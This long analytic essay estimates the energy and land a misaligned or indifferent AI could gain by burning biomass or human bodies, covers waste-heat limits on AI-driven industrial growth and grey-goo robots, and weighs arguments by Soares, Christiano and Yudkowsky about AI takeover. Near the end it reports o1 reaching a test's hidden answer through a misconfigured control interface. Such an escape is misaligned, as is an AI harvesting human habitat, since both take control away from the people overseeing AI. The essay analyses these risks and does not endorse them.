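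*Experimental study on the fuel requirements for the thermal degradation of bodies* (Yermán, Wall and colleagues, 2018) quotes an average heat of combustion of about 17 megajoules per kilogram from earlier tests. This figure can only describe the tissue that burned. Bodies are 65–70% water, so for whole bodies to average 17 megajoules per kilogram, the dry part would need to hold around 50 megajoules per kilogram, more than pure fat does. Applying the figure to whole bodies by mistake would give a total of 7 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is much too high.

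### What is left of a tree after costs

The gross figures don't subtract the energy used to collect the fuel or lost in using it. For example, a cubic metre of fresh wood contains about 9.25 gigajoules, but boiling off its water takes about 1.3 gigajoules. With present machinery, felling the tree, bringing it to a road and chipping it uses about five litres of diesel, and a lorry uses a similar amount to carry the chips 100 km and return empty. The diesel for both contains roughly 0.4 gigajoules. A good wood-fired power station then turns about 35% of the heat into electricity.

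| Stage | Gigajoules left per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Energy in the wood | 9.25 |
| After boiling off the water | 7.95 |
| After felling, chipping and transport | 7.55 |
| As electricity | 2.6 |

Collecting wood uses around 5% of the energy the wood gives. Most of the loss is in the power station, and an agent that needed heat instead of electricity would avoid it. Wild forests also don't need the energy spent on farming, which cancels much of the energy in crops grown for fuel. Grass, leaves and scattered shrubs take more energy to gather than trunks do, and roots take even more.

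After the same losses, burning the living things on an average square metre of land would yield 33 megajoules of electricity. A square metre of solar panel delivers about 3 megajoules a day, so it would produce that much in 11 days, or in about 8 if the agent left the roots in the ground. Soares's factor of ten is more accurate for electricity than for raw energy, because solar panels lose a larger share of the energy they receive than power stations do.

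### Bodies as fuel

A 50 kg body contains about 34 kg of water, which takes nearly 90 megajoules to heat and boil away. Burning the hydrogen in fat and protein produces more water vapour, which carries off another 35 megajoules. In principle, around 410 of the original 530 megajoules remain as usable heat.

Even that is hard to obtain in an open fire. Yermán and colleagues burned pig carcasses of roughly human weight on pyres, using two to nine times the pigs' weight in dry pine. They wrapped each carcass in a wool blanket to act as a wick for the melting fat. In the four tests with a single pig, they also lit an identical pyre, without a pig, 15 metres away. They estimated the heat of each fire from the height of its flames on video.

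They concluded that a body drains heat from the fire unless the wood weighs more than nine times as much as the body. Even at nine times, under ideal conditions, some organic matter survived. The wood in that test contained about 8,900 megajoules, some 15 times the energy in the pig. They explain that a flame on flesh must also heat water and bone. As the fat burns away, the flame weakens and loses a growing share of its heat to material that can't burn, until the flame goes out. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, a pig left to burn by itself went out after six hours with about half its mass remaining.

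Crematoria control the air and temperature much better, but still use added fuel. The UK government's guidance *Crematoria* (2026) says most British cremators run on natural gas or liquefied petroleum gas. An average cremation in the United States takes about as much energy as two tanks of petrol, according to National Geographic. That is roughly 3,300 megajoules, nearly five times the energy in Cole's 66 kg man.

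A body could still yield net energy despite these results. Crematoria are designed to destroy all tissue, one body at a time, and their operators have little reason to save heat. A plant designed to produce energy would first shred the material and dry it with waste heat from its furnace. Rendering plants already turn animal carcasses into fat and dry meal, both of which burn well. If an energy plant captured all 410 megajoules and converted 35% of them to electricity, it would get about 143 megajoules from an average person, as much as one square metre of solar panel generates in seven weeks.

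The plant would also need a supply of bodies. Cole points out that a human carcass gave prehistoric hunters much less food than a horse, a bison or a mammoth, and that people were probably harder to hunt than small game because they can fight, run and think. He takes this as a sign that cannibalism often had social motives. Trees would also be easier for a machine to collect as fuel because they don't move.

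### When a one-time fuel would matter

The value of a fixed amount of fuel depends on how much power the agent already has. The table shows how long various sources take to supply the same energy:

| Source | Energy in all living things | Energy in all human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Present human energy supply | 34 years | 2.4 days |
| Solar panels on all land | 45 days | 13 minutes |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 33 hours | 23 seconds |
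| The Sun's entire output | 53 microseconds | 10 nanoseconds |

Soares argues that extra energy would let an AI think, design or launch space probes sooner. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an earlier start would give it a few more of them. A simple model shows how much time the fuel could save. Suppose that energy is the only limit on the agent's growth, that its power supply P doubles every year, and that a solar panel repays the energy spent on making it in about a year, as present panels roughly do. Fuel that yields an amount of electricity E then pays for extra panels with an output of E ÷ 1 year, and

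head start in years = log₂(1 + extra output ÷ P)

Burning all plants and other life above ground would yield about 3.4 zettajoules of electricity after the losses above, enough to add 107 terawatts. This would give an agent that starts with the world's present electricity supply of 3.7 terawatts a head start of almost five years, but would give one that has already covered the land with solar panels only 11 days.

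In practice, an agent couldn't get the five years, because at that stage it wouldn't have the machines to collect the fuel. Loggers cut about 4 billion cubic metres of wood a year, and at that rate clearing everything above ground would take around 320 years. A year of logging would give a head start of about six weeks. Existing mines and wells supply about 14 times as much energy each year as that harvest contains, so an agent in a hurry would do better to take over the fossil fuel industry.

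Self-copying machines that feed on plants where they stand could escape this limit, since they would need no lorries or power stations and their numbers would grow with their food supply. But they would face another limit, because they couldn't build with the carbon they burned. Freitas assumes that such robots would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they build. If they were made of carbon and got all their energy from living matter, they would have to burn 2.7 kg of carbon for every kilogram they kept, so only about a quarter of the carbon in living things would end up in robots. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so lack of air wouldn't stop them.

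In his reply to Soares, Christiano accepts that burning the biosphere could speed up development slightly, but calls the gain "a rounding error" compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth habitable. He sees an important exception if several AIs are fighting over resources. A lead of a couple of days could then give one of them a much larger share, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from the delay. In that case, wood and crops might be worth burning, especially near a site where other fuel was short.

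Human bodies add very little even in that case. By the same model, converting the bodies of everyone alive into electricity would give an agent with today's electricity supply a head start of about five days. An agent with solar panels on all land would gain five and a half minutes. Both figures leave out the time and machines needed to round up 8.3 billion people.

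## How much heat Earth can shed while staying habitable

The heat from human energy use warms Earth by only a few hundredths of a degree. A hundredfold increase would add about 3°C, as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Most of the places where people now live would become too hot for them at somewhere between 400 and 1,300 times today's use. An agent could therefore ruin the human habitat by running too many machines, even if it had no interest in the habitat itself. The amount of warming depends heavily on the power source, because solar panels on the ground add far less heat than reactors do.

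### From terawatts to degrees

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever it does on the way. Spread evenly over Earth's surface, 19 terawatts comes to

19.0 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.10 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.037 W/m²

while Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre.

Earth loses heat to space only as infrared radiation. The hotter a body is, the more it radiates, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

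radiated power per square metre = σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A body that radiates 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of 255 K, or −18°C. Earth's surface averages about 15°C because greenhouse gases absorb most of the radiation from the ground, so the radiation that escapes comes mainly from cold air several kilometres up. If people add a flow of new heat Q, the radiating temperature must rise to

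T = ((240 + Q) ÷ σ)^¼

and the surface warms by roughly the same number of degrees.

This formula ignores feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow exposes darker ground. Climate scientists summarise these effects by estimating the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3°C (very likely between 2 and 5). In other words, each degree of warming lets Earth shed only about 1.3 watts more per square metre, compared with 3.8 without feedbacks:

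warming with feedbacks ≈ Q ÷ 1.3

| Power use compared with today | Terawatts | New heat (W/m²) | Warming before feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 19 | 0.037 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 10 times | 190 | 0.37 | 0.1°C | 0.3°C |
| 100 times | 1,900 | 3.7 | 1°C | 3°C |
| 300 times | 5,700 | 11 | 3°C | 9°C |
| 1,000 times | 19,000 | 37 | 9°C | Over 25°C |
| 10,000 times | 190,000 | 370 | 67°C | Oceans boil away |

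The simple rule for feedbacks fails somewhere near the bottom of the table. Above a certain temperature, the air holds so much water vapour from the sea that further warming hardly increases the radiation that escapes, and the surface keeps heating up. In simulations of a brighter Sun, this runaway starts when sunlight increases by between 6% and a little over 20%. That is 14 to 50 watts per square metre, or about 400 to 1,300 times the heat from present energy use.

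Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use nearly the same balance without feedbacks. They scale up the surface temperature instead of the radiating temperature, so a thousandfold increase in waste heat gives 10.6°C of warming instead of 9.4°C. They compared their formula with a climate simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100, with 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre. The low end of their estimate was 0.36°C, and the simulation gave 0.44–0.54°C. This is only a rough test, because winds carry heat out of a region but not off the planet.

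Balbi and Lingam note that waste heat already contributes to warming in large, dense cities. If all 19 terawatts of it came out on the world's 1.6 million km² of built-up land, it would average 12 watts per square metre there.

### Which energy sources add heat

Burning fossil fuels and running nuclear reactors releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Satellites that beamed power down would deliver sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth. All of this energy becomes additional heat. Wind turbines and dams use energy that sunlight has already brought to the surface, and friction would have turned it into heat anyway.

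Solar panels fall in between. They add heat only if they are darker than the ground they cover, so that they absorb light that used to bounce back:

new heat per watt of electricity = (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ efficiency

Balbi and Lingam assume ideal solar panels that reflect nothing, convert all the light they absorb to electricity, and replace a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight, as Earth does as a whole. Each watt of electricity then adds 0.3 watts of heat. They call this a lower bound, and present panels in a desert would add much more. A panel that reflects 10% of the light and is 19% efficient overall adds about 1.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity on pale sand, which reflects about 35%. It adds 0.5 watts on grassland and only 0.1 on dark forest. The true figures are somewhat lower because clouds and air absorb part of what the ground reflects.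 A nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

If each watt of solar power adds 0.5 watts of new heat, the 5,200 terawatts from solar panels on all land would warm Earth by about 4°C, including feedbacks. The panels would by then cover all farmland, so an agent that relied on them would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Fusion and power beamed from space are not limited by land in this way. An agent could run thousands of terawatts of reactors on a small fraction of the land, and the heat alone would make Earth uninhabitable for people.

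### The heat that people and crops can stand

A resting body must shed about 100 watts of heat. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body can do this only by sweating, and sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach and is read from a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. If it is higher than skin temperature, about 35°C, even a naked person in the shade with a fan and unlimited water can't lose heat. A 50 kg body that shed no heat would warm by about 2°C an hour and reach 42°C, which is usually fatal, in under three hours.

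The practical limit is lower. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University put healthy young adults in a heated chamber and found that their core temperature began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air. The limit is lower still for old people and outdoor workers.

In 2010, the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would start to exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11–12°C most of today's population would live in such regions. Balbi and Lingam think 12°C may be too high a limit, and use about 6°C as their threshold for a biosphere like Earth's. They take this figure from Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, who modeled how species die out when the species they depend on disappear. In those models, rapid warming of about 6°C could be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. This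 threshold is less certain than the wet-bulb limit because it depends on simulated food webs rather than the physics of the body.

Crops would probably fail before people overheated, because people can shelter in air-conditioned buildings but there is no way to air-condition 16 million km² of cropland. Agronomists who combined several methods in 2017 found that each degree Celsius of global warming lowers average yields by about 7% for maize, 6% for wheat and 3% for rice if farmers don't adapt. Those rates don't hold for large warming. The loss per degree probably increases, because a few days above the high thirties during flowering can leave maize or rice with hardly any grain.

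| Warming | Effect | New heat needed before feedbacks | New heat needed with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible ecological collapse, severe crop losses | 630 times today's | 210 times |
| 12°C | Lethal heat where most people now live | 1,300 times | 420 times |
| 85°C | Water boils at sea level | 14,000 times | Runaway warming comes first |

Even without feedbacks, it takes less than a tenth as much heat to make most inhabited land lethal as it does to boil water.

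Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put the most heat that people could safely release at about 1,000 terawatts, roughly 50 times present energy use. He also reported speculation among climatologists that 2,000 terawatts might melt the polar ice caps. With feedbacks, 1,000 terawatts means 1.5°C of warming and 2,000 means 3°C, so his limit is fairly cautious. He wanted to know how many microscopic robots the planet could support. He estimated that active nanorobots use 10 kilowatts per kilogram, so 1,000 terawatts would run only 100 million tonnes of them. That is a quarter of the mass of all human bodies, so such machines could reach the heat limit long before they ran short of material.

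### How long energy use could keep growing

Balbi and Lingam recount that the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that heat from human energy use would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. People then used about 6 terawatts, so his forecast required growth of roughly 5% a year, the rate at the time. Energy use has grown by only about 2% a year on average since the 1960s, and at that rate the same increase would take nearly 500 years.

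Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose inhabitants increase their energy use by 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from around 1800, when people used about 0.7 terawatts. Counting from today, their formula reaches 6°C after about 640 years at 1% growth and 320 years at 2%. They regard the result as fairly robust because a tenfold error in the waste heat would move the 1% date by only about 230 years. They accept that the assumption of continued growth is the weak point, and discuss societies that stop growing or move their industry into space.

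A much shorter estimate comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that if energy use grows by 15% a year, waste heat will bring Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years. Their formula is

years = ln(final energy use ÷ present energy use) ÷ growth rate = 10.0 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67

The 15% is the recent growth rate of the world's data centres, all counted as AI. But the formula applies that rate to all human energy use, now 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, or 0.24% of that. Energy use by factories, cars and heating has never grown at close to 15% a year for long. With 1.5 exajoules as the starting point, the same formula gives 107 years.

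In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith assume AI grows at 15% a year and everything else at 2%. They also expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050, but that date is right only if all other use stops growing. If other use keeps growing at the recent 2.9% a year, AI would match it closer to 2059.

The 67-year estimate is too long for two more reasons. It starts from 255 K, as though Earth had no greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K shortens it to 62 years. It also uses boiling as the threshold, but people would die long before that, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out. The post, however, mistakes the estimate's starting figure for the demand from data centres alone. If data centres kept growing by 15% a year from their actual size, they would use a hundred times today's total energy supply in about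 71 years, enough to warm Earth by 3°C if all of it were new heat. This is close to 67 years only by coincidence, since that estimate was for boiling.

Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, expects economic growth to reach a thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. Energy use that grew by 30% a year would increase about 900-fold in 26 years, which is within the dangerous range above. These forecasts rely on much the same physics and differ mostly in their growth rates.

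### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary and warn of ecological collapse within 6.5 years. Their calculation has two steps. They take Earth to be 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and multiply by the heat needed to warm the planet's surface by a degree, nearly all of which goes into the upper ocean:

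0.3°C × 4.76 × 10²³ J/°C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ J

They then divide by 2.19 × 10²² joules, the heat Earth gains each year because it absorbs more energy from the Sun than it radiates away. The result is 6.5 years.

AI doesn't appear in this calculation. Greenhouse gases and changes in haze and cloud cause almost all of the heat gain, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". All the world's data centres use about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, and switching them all off would lengthen the countdown by four to five hours. Data centres give off about 0.0001 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* gives an average energy imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013–25.

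Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which heat from uncontrolled AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would take extra heat averaging about 200 to 430 terawatts over the period, or 11 to 23 times all the power people now use. Carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply data centres matters much more than the heat, but their calculation doesn't cover it.

The date is a reasonable forecast of when warming will pass 1.5°C. PIK's *Earth's heat imbalance reaches record high as human-caused warming hits 1.37°C* (2026) forecasts that this will happen within about four years. But 1.5°C is a political target that countries chose to limit the damage, and the calculation doesn't show that ecosystems collapse worldwide at that point. At present temperatures, Earth still radiates more heat as it warms, and the rate approaches a maximum only near the runaway described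 above. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first part of Zhu and Zhu's work, is therefore mistaken in saying that Earth's outlet for heat is already close to its maximum capacity.

### Machines that consume the biosphere

Freitas used heat to estimate how fast self-copying robots could convert all living matter into more robots. He treated Earth as a ball that absorbs all the sunlight reaching it and has no greenhouse effect, which gives an average temperature of 281 K (8°C). If the robots are to warm it by no more than 4°C, they can release about 10,000 terawatts. He assumed 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter and 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, so the time they need is

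5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ s

or about 20 months. Robots working faster would run hotter and be easier to notice. Freitas took this as good news, because satellites could detect the heat early enough for people to respond.

The energy total is much too high for robots that live on biomass. All living things hold only about 2 × 10²² joules, a twenty-fifth of what he has the robots release. He applied the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, water included, although it is the cost of each kilogram of finished robot. With no more than the chemical energy that exists, his own formula gives much shorter times:

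| Warming that the robots cause | Freitas's time | Time if they release only the energy in living things |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 23 days |
| 19°C | 4 months | 4 days |
| 39°C | 7 weeks | 2 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | 2 weeks | 15 hours |

Even the last column overstates the limit on fast robots, because the formula leaves out the heat the planet can store. Freitas puts the heat capacity of the atmosphere at 5 × 10²¹ joules per degree. If robots released all 2 × 10²² joules into the air in an afternoon, the air would warm by an average of 4°C. A thin layer of still air insulates leaves and soil, so heat could still build up around the robots. This local heating would probably slow them more than global warming would.

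Soon after the paper appeared, Peter McCluskey raised a different objection in a mailing-list message, *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000). He argued that robots could destroy the biosphere without converting all of it. They might turn 10% of the living matter they reached into new robots and store the other 90% in a "stomach" for later, which would let them spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. They could also move heat away from the advancing edge. He concluded that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things. That energy is small, since even felling and chipping a tree with present machinery takes only about 2% of the energy in its wood.

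McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough, citing AIDS, wildfires and invasions as dangers that people noticed early but failed to contain. Given his objection and the smaller energy total, waste heat offers little protection against such machines, if anyone could build them.

### How fast automated industry could grow

Ordinary factories run by AI are a less speculative route to the heat limit. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect that AI directing human workers will raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and factories could double in number about once a year with present physical technology. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, even under heavy regulation.

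Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, estimates the fastest growth that energy supply would allow. He uses tables of what each American industry buys from the others and assumes that robots and computers do all the work. With today's mix of fuels, the whole economy would take at least 7 months to double. If it ran on electricity from present solar panels, it would take at least 17 months, because each panel takes over a year to generate as much energy as went into making it and the power system around it.

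He then designs a power system for speed instead of durability. The panels are plastic films a tenth of a millimetre thick that lie on the ground and last a year, and iron-air batteries store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 km long, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. Allowing for the factories that make it and for delays between them, it could double every 16 days.

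| Pace of growth | Time to 100 times today's power | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year, as in the past decade | 330 years | 500 years |
| 30% a year | 18 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every 17 months (present solar panels) | 10 years | Not enough land |
| Doubling every year | 7 years | 10 years |
| Doubling every 7 months (today's fuels) | 4 years | Not enough fuel in reserves |
| Doubling every 16 days (Binder's panels) | 3.5 months | Not enough land |

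Binder presents his figures as upper bounds for energy supply, and other industries could be slower. Chips and robots have long supply chains, which he finds hard to analyse from first principles. His panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, and of tin near 1,000, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs may not need caesium. The 16-day figure also depends on materials that have not yet proved durable enough, including a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours.

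If fossil fuel use doubled every 7 months from its present level, industry would burn all proven reserves in under four years. By then, the burning would give off about 3 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, and the carbon dioxide it had released would trap a similar amount or a little less. The heat would stop with the burning, but much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

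The only rows that reach a thousandfold increase therefore need a large new source of heat on Earth, which in practice means nuclear power. Binder considers fission plants too slow to build for very fast growth and fusion too speculative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume the opposite in a fictional scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As The Spectator describes it, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Starting from a single one-kilowatt generator, hourly doubling would bring the total to 19,000 terawatts in about 44 hours. Nobody has shown that such a machine is possible, but the oceans contain enough fusion fuel to run it.

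The ocean would delay the warming, though not for long. Over a few months, heat reaches mainly the top 70 metres or so of water. Warming that layer by 1°C takes about 10²³ joules, so warming it by 12°C in six months would take about 76,000 terawatts, or 4,000 times present energy use. MIRI's forecast of an uninhabitable Earth within months could therefore come true only if industry had already doubled its energy use about twelve times from today's level. If growth stopped at a thousandfold increase, the same warming would take several years.

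*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, argues that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block AI-driven growth this century. That holds for the first few doublings, but at 30% annual growth, energy use would reach the dangerous range within about 25 years unless it grew much more slowly than output or industry moved off the planet.

Several things could slow growth well before then. Nachtrieb and Smith mention rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware, and a shortage of human-written text to train AI on. Regulation could also slow growth, although Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Even cutting the energy needed for every task to a tenth would delay the limit by only slightly more than three doublings, or about three years at the pace Davidson and Hadshar expect.

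An agent could also raise the limit by blocking some sunlight with shades in space, which Balbi and Lingam mention. Blocking 1% would make room for about 1,200 terawatts of new heat, 64 times present energy use. Freitas rejected giant sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis. That is a fair objection to blocking a tenth or more of the light, but not to blocking 1%.

Moving the machines into space would avoid the problem. Radiation is the only way to get rid of heat in a vacuum, which Zhu and Zhu raise as an objection, but a data centre in orbit would need only about a third as much radiator area as solar panel area. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, while a solar panel in orbit produces around 300 watts of electricity per square metre. Launching the equipment would be harder than cooling it, at least until factories in space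 can make it there.

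## What human bodies and human habitat would each be worth

Human bodies are worth almost nothing as fuel or material, but the land that feeds them is worth a great deal to an agent whose industry is still on Earth. Today's farmland receives as much solar energy in about eight minutes as all human bodies contain. For an agent that can build around the Sun and in other galaxies, Earth is a tiny part of what it could have. Even a very small reason to spare people could then outweigh the gain from taking their habitat, but an agent with no reason to spare them would still take it.

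### Bodies, life, land and sunlight in one table

| | Mass (kg) | Energy from burning it once (J) | Continuous power (TW) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.83 | Factor of 1.5 in energy |
| All living things | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²² | 130 | Factor of 1.7 in mass and energy |
| Human-made mass | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | At least 10²⁰ | 19 | Up to a factor of 2 in mass |
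| Farmland | – | – | 8,800 | A third higher if all open grazing land counts |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | – | – | 173,500 | Under 1% |
| The Sun's whole output | – | – | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | Under 1% |

The power column gives metabolism for human bodies, plant and algal growth for living things, the economy's energy supply for human-made mass, and sunlight for the other rows. The energy figure for human-made mass is a rough minimum for the plastic, wood and asphalt now in use. Even that minimum is 25 times the energy in people, so an agent looking for fuel in a city would get more from these materials than from human bodies.

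The farmland figure is new. *The energy balance over land and oceans*, a comparison of 43 climate models with measurements from the ground and from satellites, estimates that an average square metre of land receives 184 watts of sunlight. FAO counts 48 million km² of farmland, so

4.8 × 10¹³ m² × 184 W/m² ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ W

or 8,800 terawatts. Dividing the two stocks of energy by this flow gives

human bodies: 4 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ W ≈ 450 seconds

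all living things: 2 × 10²² J ÷ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ W ≈ 2.3 million seconds

or about eight minutes and 26 days. The uncertainty in the stocks widens these to between 6 and 11 minutes for bodies, and between 16 and 46 days for all life. Farmland may be a little sunnier or cloudier than average land, but a 10% error would change the result for bodies by less than a minute.

Converting everything to electricity changes the comparison little. Solar panels covering all farmland would generate about 1,700 terawatts. They would take 12 minutes to produce as much electricity as burning all human bodies in an efficient power station, or about half an hour with the usual gaps between rows of panels.

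The same comparison works for one person. An average body could yield about 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth $4 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That person's share of the world's farmland is 5,800 square metres, and panels covering it would generate 200 kilowatts, or $175,000 worth of electricity a year. In a year, the land would produce about 44,000 times as much electricity as the body could yield in total. Building panels on that scale would make electricity far cheaper, but it wouldn't change this ratio.

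### When any net gain is enough

These ratios don't refute Soares's point that an indifferent AI can harvest every source with a positive net yield. Bodies could be such a source in some places. The forty kilowatt-hours from one body would drive an electric car about 220 km, so a machine that travelled much less than that for each body could gain energy overall, as it would in a city.

Suppose a machine can either collect one human body for energy or lay one square metre of solar panel in the same time. In seven weeks the panel would produce as much electricity as the body, and it would then continue for years. An agent would therefore lay panels until it ran out of places to put them, and only then collect bodies. By that point it would have covered the farmland, so people would have starved long before their bodies became worth collecting.

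Soares also expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. But the AI wouldn't need human atoms for this, because every element in the body has a richer ordinary source. It could build the better partner from coal, air and rock. People would still lose out if the new partner needed their land or power.

Soares's conclusion also depends on the AI being completely indifferent. Replying to critics under the post, he wrote that it explains only why an indifferent AI would kill people. He treats the likelihood of indifference as a separate question, and he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving all of alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend).

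### The smallest habitat that could feed everyone

An agent that wanted people's land wouldn't have to take all of it, because 8.3 billion people could live on much less than today's farmland. Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) reports that giving up animal products would cut farmland from about 4 billion hectares to 1 billion, or 10 million km². Bangladesh has about 1,300 people per square kilometre and grows most of its own food with ordinary farming. At that density, everyone alive would fit on 6.4 million km², including towns.

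Researchers who design life support for space have planned for much smaller growing areas. According to *Plant and microbial science and technology as cornerstones*, a review of that work, 40–50 square metres of brightly lit crops would supply one person's calories and oxygen and absorb the carbon dioxide they breathe out. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a 528-square-metre greenhouse with 21 crops that would meet all the nutritional needs of 18 astronauts, using about 29 square metres for each.

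In a test close to this, three crew members lived for 105 days in Lunar Palace, a sealed habitat in China with 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that the plants could absorb the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men. Twenty-three square metres per person is therefore about the minimum for air. The trial is weaker evidence about food, because the crew also ate supplies they had brought in.

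These small areas need a lot of light. The review's figure of 40–50 square metres assumes more than 500 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, which is about 110 watts of visible light. Good LED lamps use roughly 170 watts of electricity to produce that much. If they shone day and night on 45 square metres, they would use

45 m² × 170 W/m² ≈ 7.5 kW per person

or about 62 terawatts for everyone, three times the present energy supply of the whole economy. Greenhouses could use sunlight instead. Average sunlight, after losses in the glass, provides about half as much visible light as the lamps, so each person would need around 85 square metres.

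Food doesn't have to come from plants. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) compares crops with edible microbes grown using solar electricity. If, as a rough assumption, a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, a square metre of panel would provide 7 watts of food and 14 square metres would feed one person. Nobody has lived on such a diet, so that area is closer to a physical lower limit than to a plan.

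| Way of feeding everyone | Area per person (m²) | Total area (million km²) | Compared with today's farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's farmland | 5,800 | 48 | 100% |
| Plant-based diet | 1,200 | 10 | 21% |
| Bangladesh's density, including towns | 770 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Sunlit greenhouses | 85 | 0.7 | 1.5% |
| Crops under lamps, without the power supply | 45 | 0.37 | 0.8% |
| Solar-powered microbes | 14 | 0.12 | 0.2% |

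A habitat that keeps everyone alive, with housing, workshops and a reserve against crop failure, would need perhaps one to two million square kilometres of greenhouses and buildings, or 2–4% of the area people farm now. This estimate scales up a trial with three people by a factor of nearly three billion, so it could be far off. Schramski and colleagues hold that nothing can replace living biomass and that nobody knows how much of it human life requires. The trials suggest that food and air alone require very little of it, but they don't show that a society could last for generations without wild pollinators, soils and seas.

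An agent could therefore take nearly all the farmland without starving anyone, as long as it first built greenhouses to replace it. At an assumed 100 kg per square metre, greenhouses for everyone would weigh about 70 billion tonnes. Industry now adds 30 billion tonnes of human-made objects a year, so the greenhouses would take more than two years of its entire output. An industry a hundred times larger could make them in about nine days.

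### The price of a little sunlight

In MIRI's essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and must decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. The cost of the gap is a calculation. At Earth's distance of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, so the Sun's whole output is

4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹)² × 1,361 ≈ 3.83 × 10²⁶ W

and Earth's share is

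1.735 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.83 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion, in agreement with the simpler comparison of areas. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote "one part in 2.2 billion" in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The percentage printed next to it, 0.0000045%, is a hundred times too high.

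Yudkowsky compares the gap to $77 out of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that isn't a reason for him to do it. This narrow analogy refutes the claim that a large solar system makes people safe, because the size of the solar system affects only what share of its resources sparing them would take, not the motive for sparing them.

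Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He reasons that companies train AIs to solve hard problems and that this training favours AIs that don't give up. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, started a new copy of the target, and had it print the secret answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, since o1 stopped once it had the answer.

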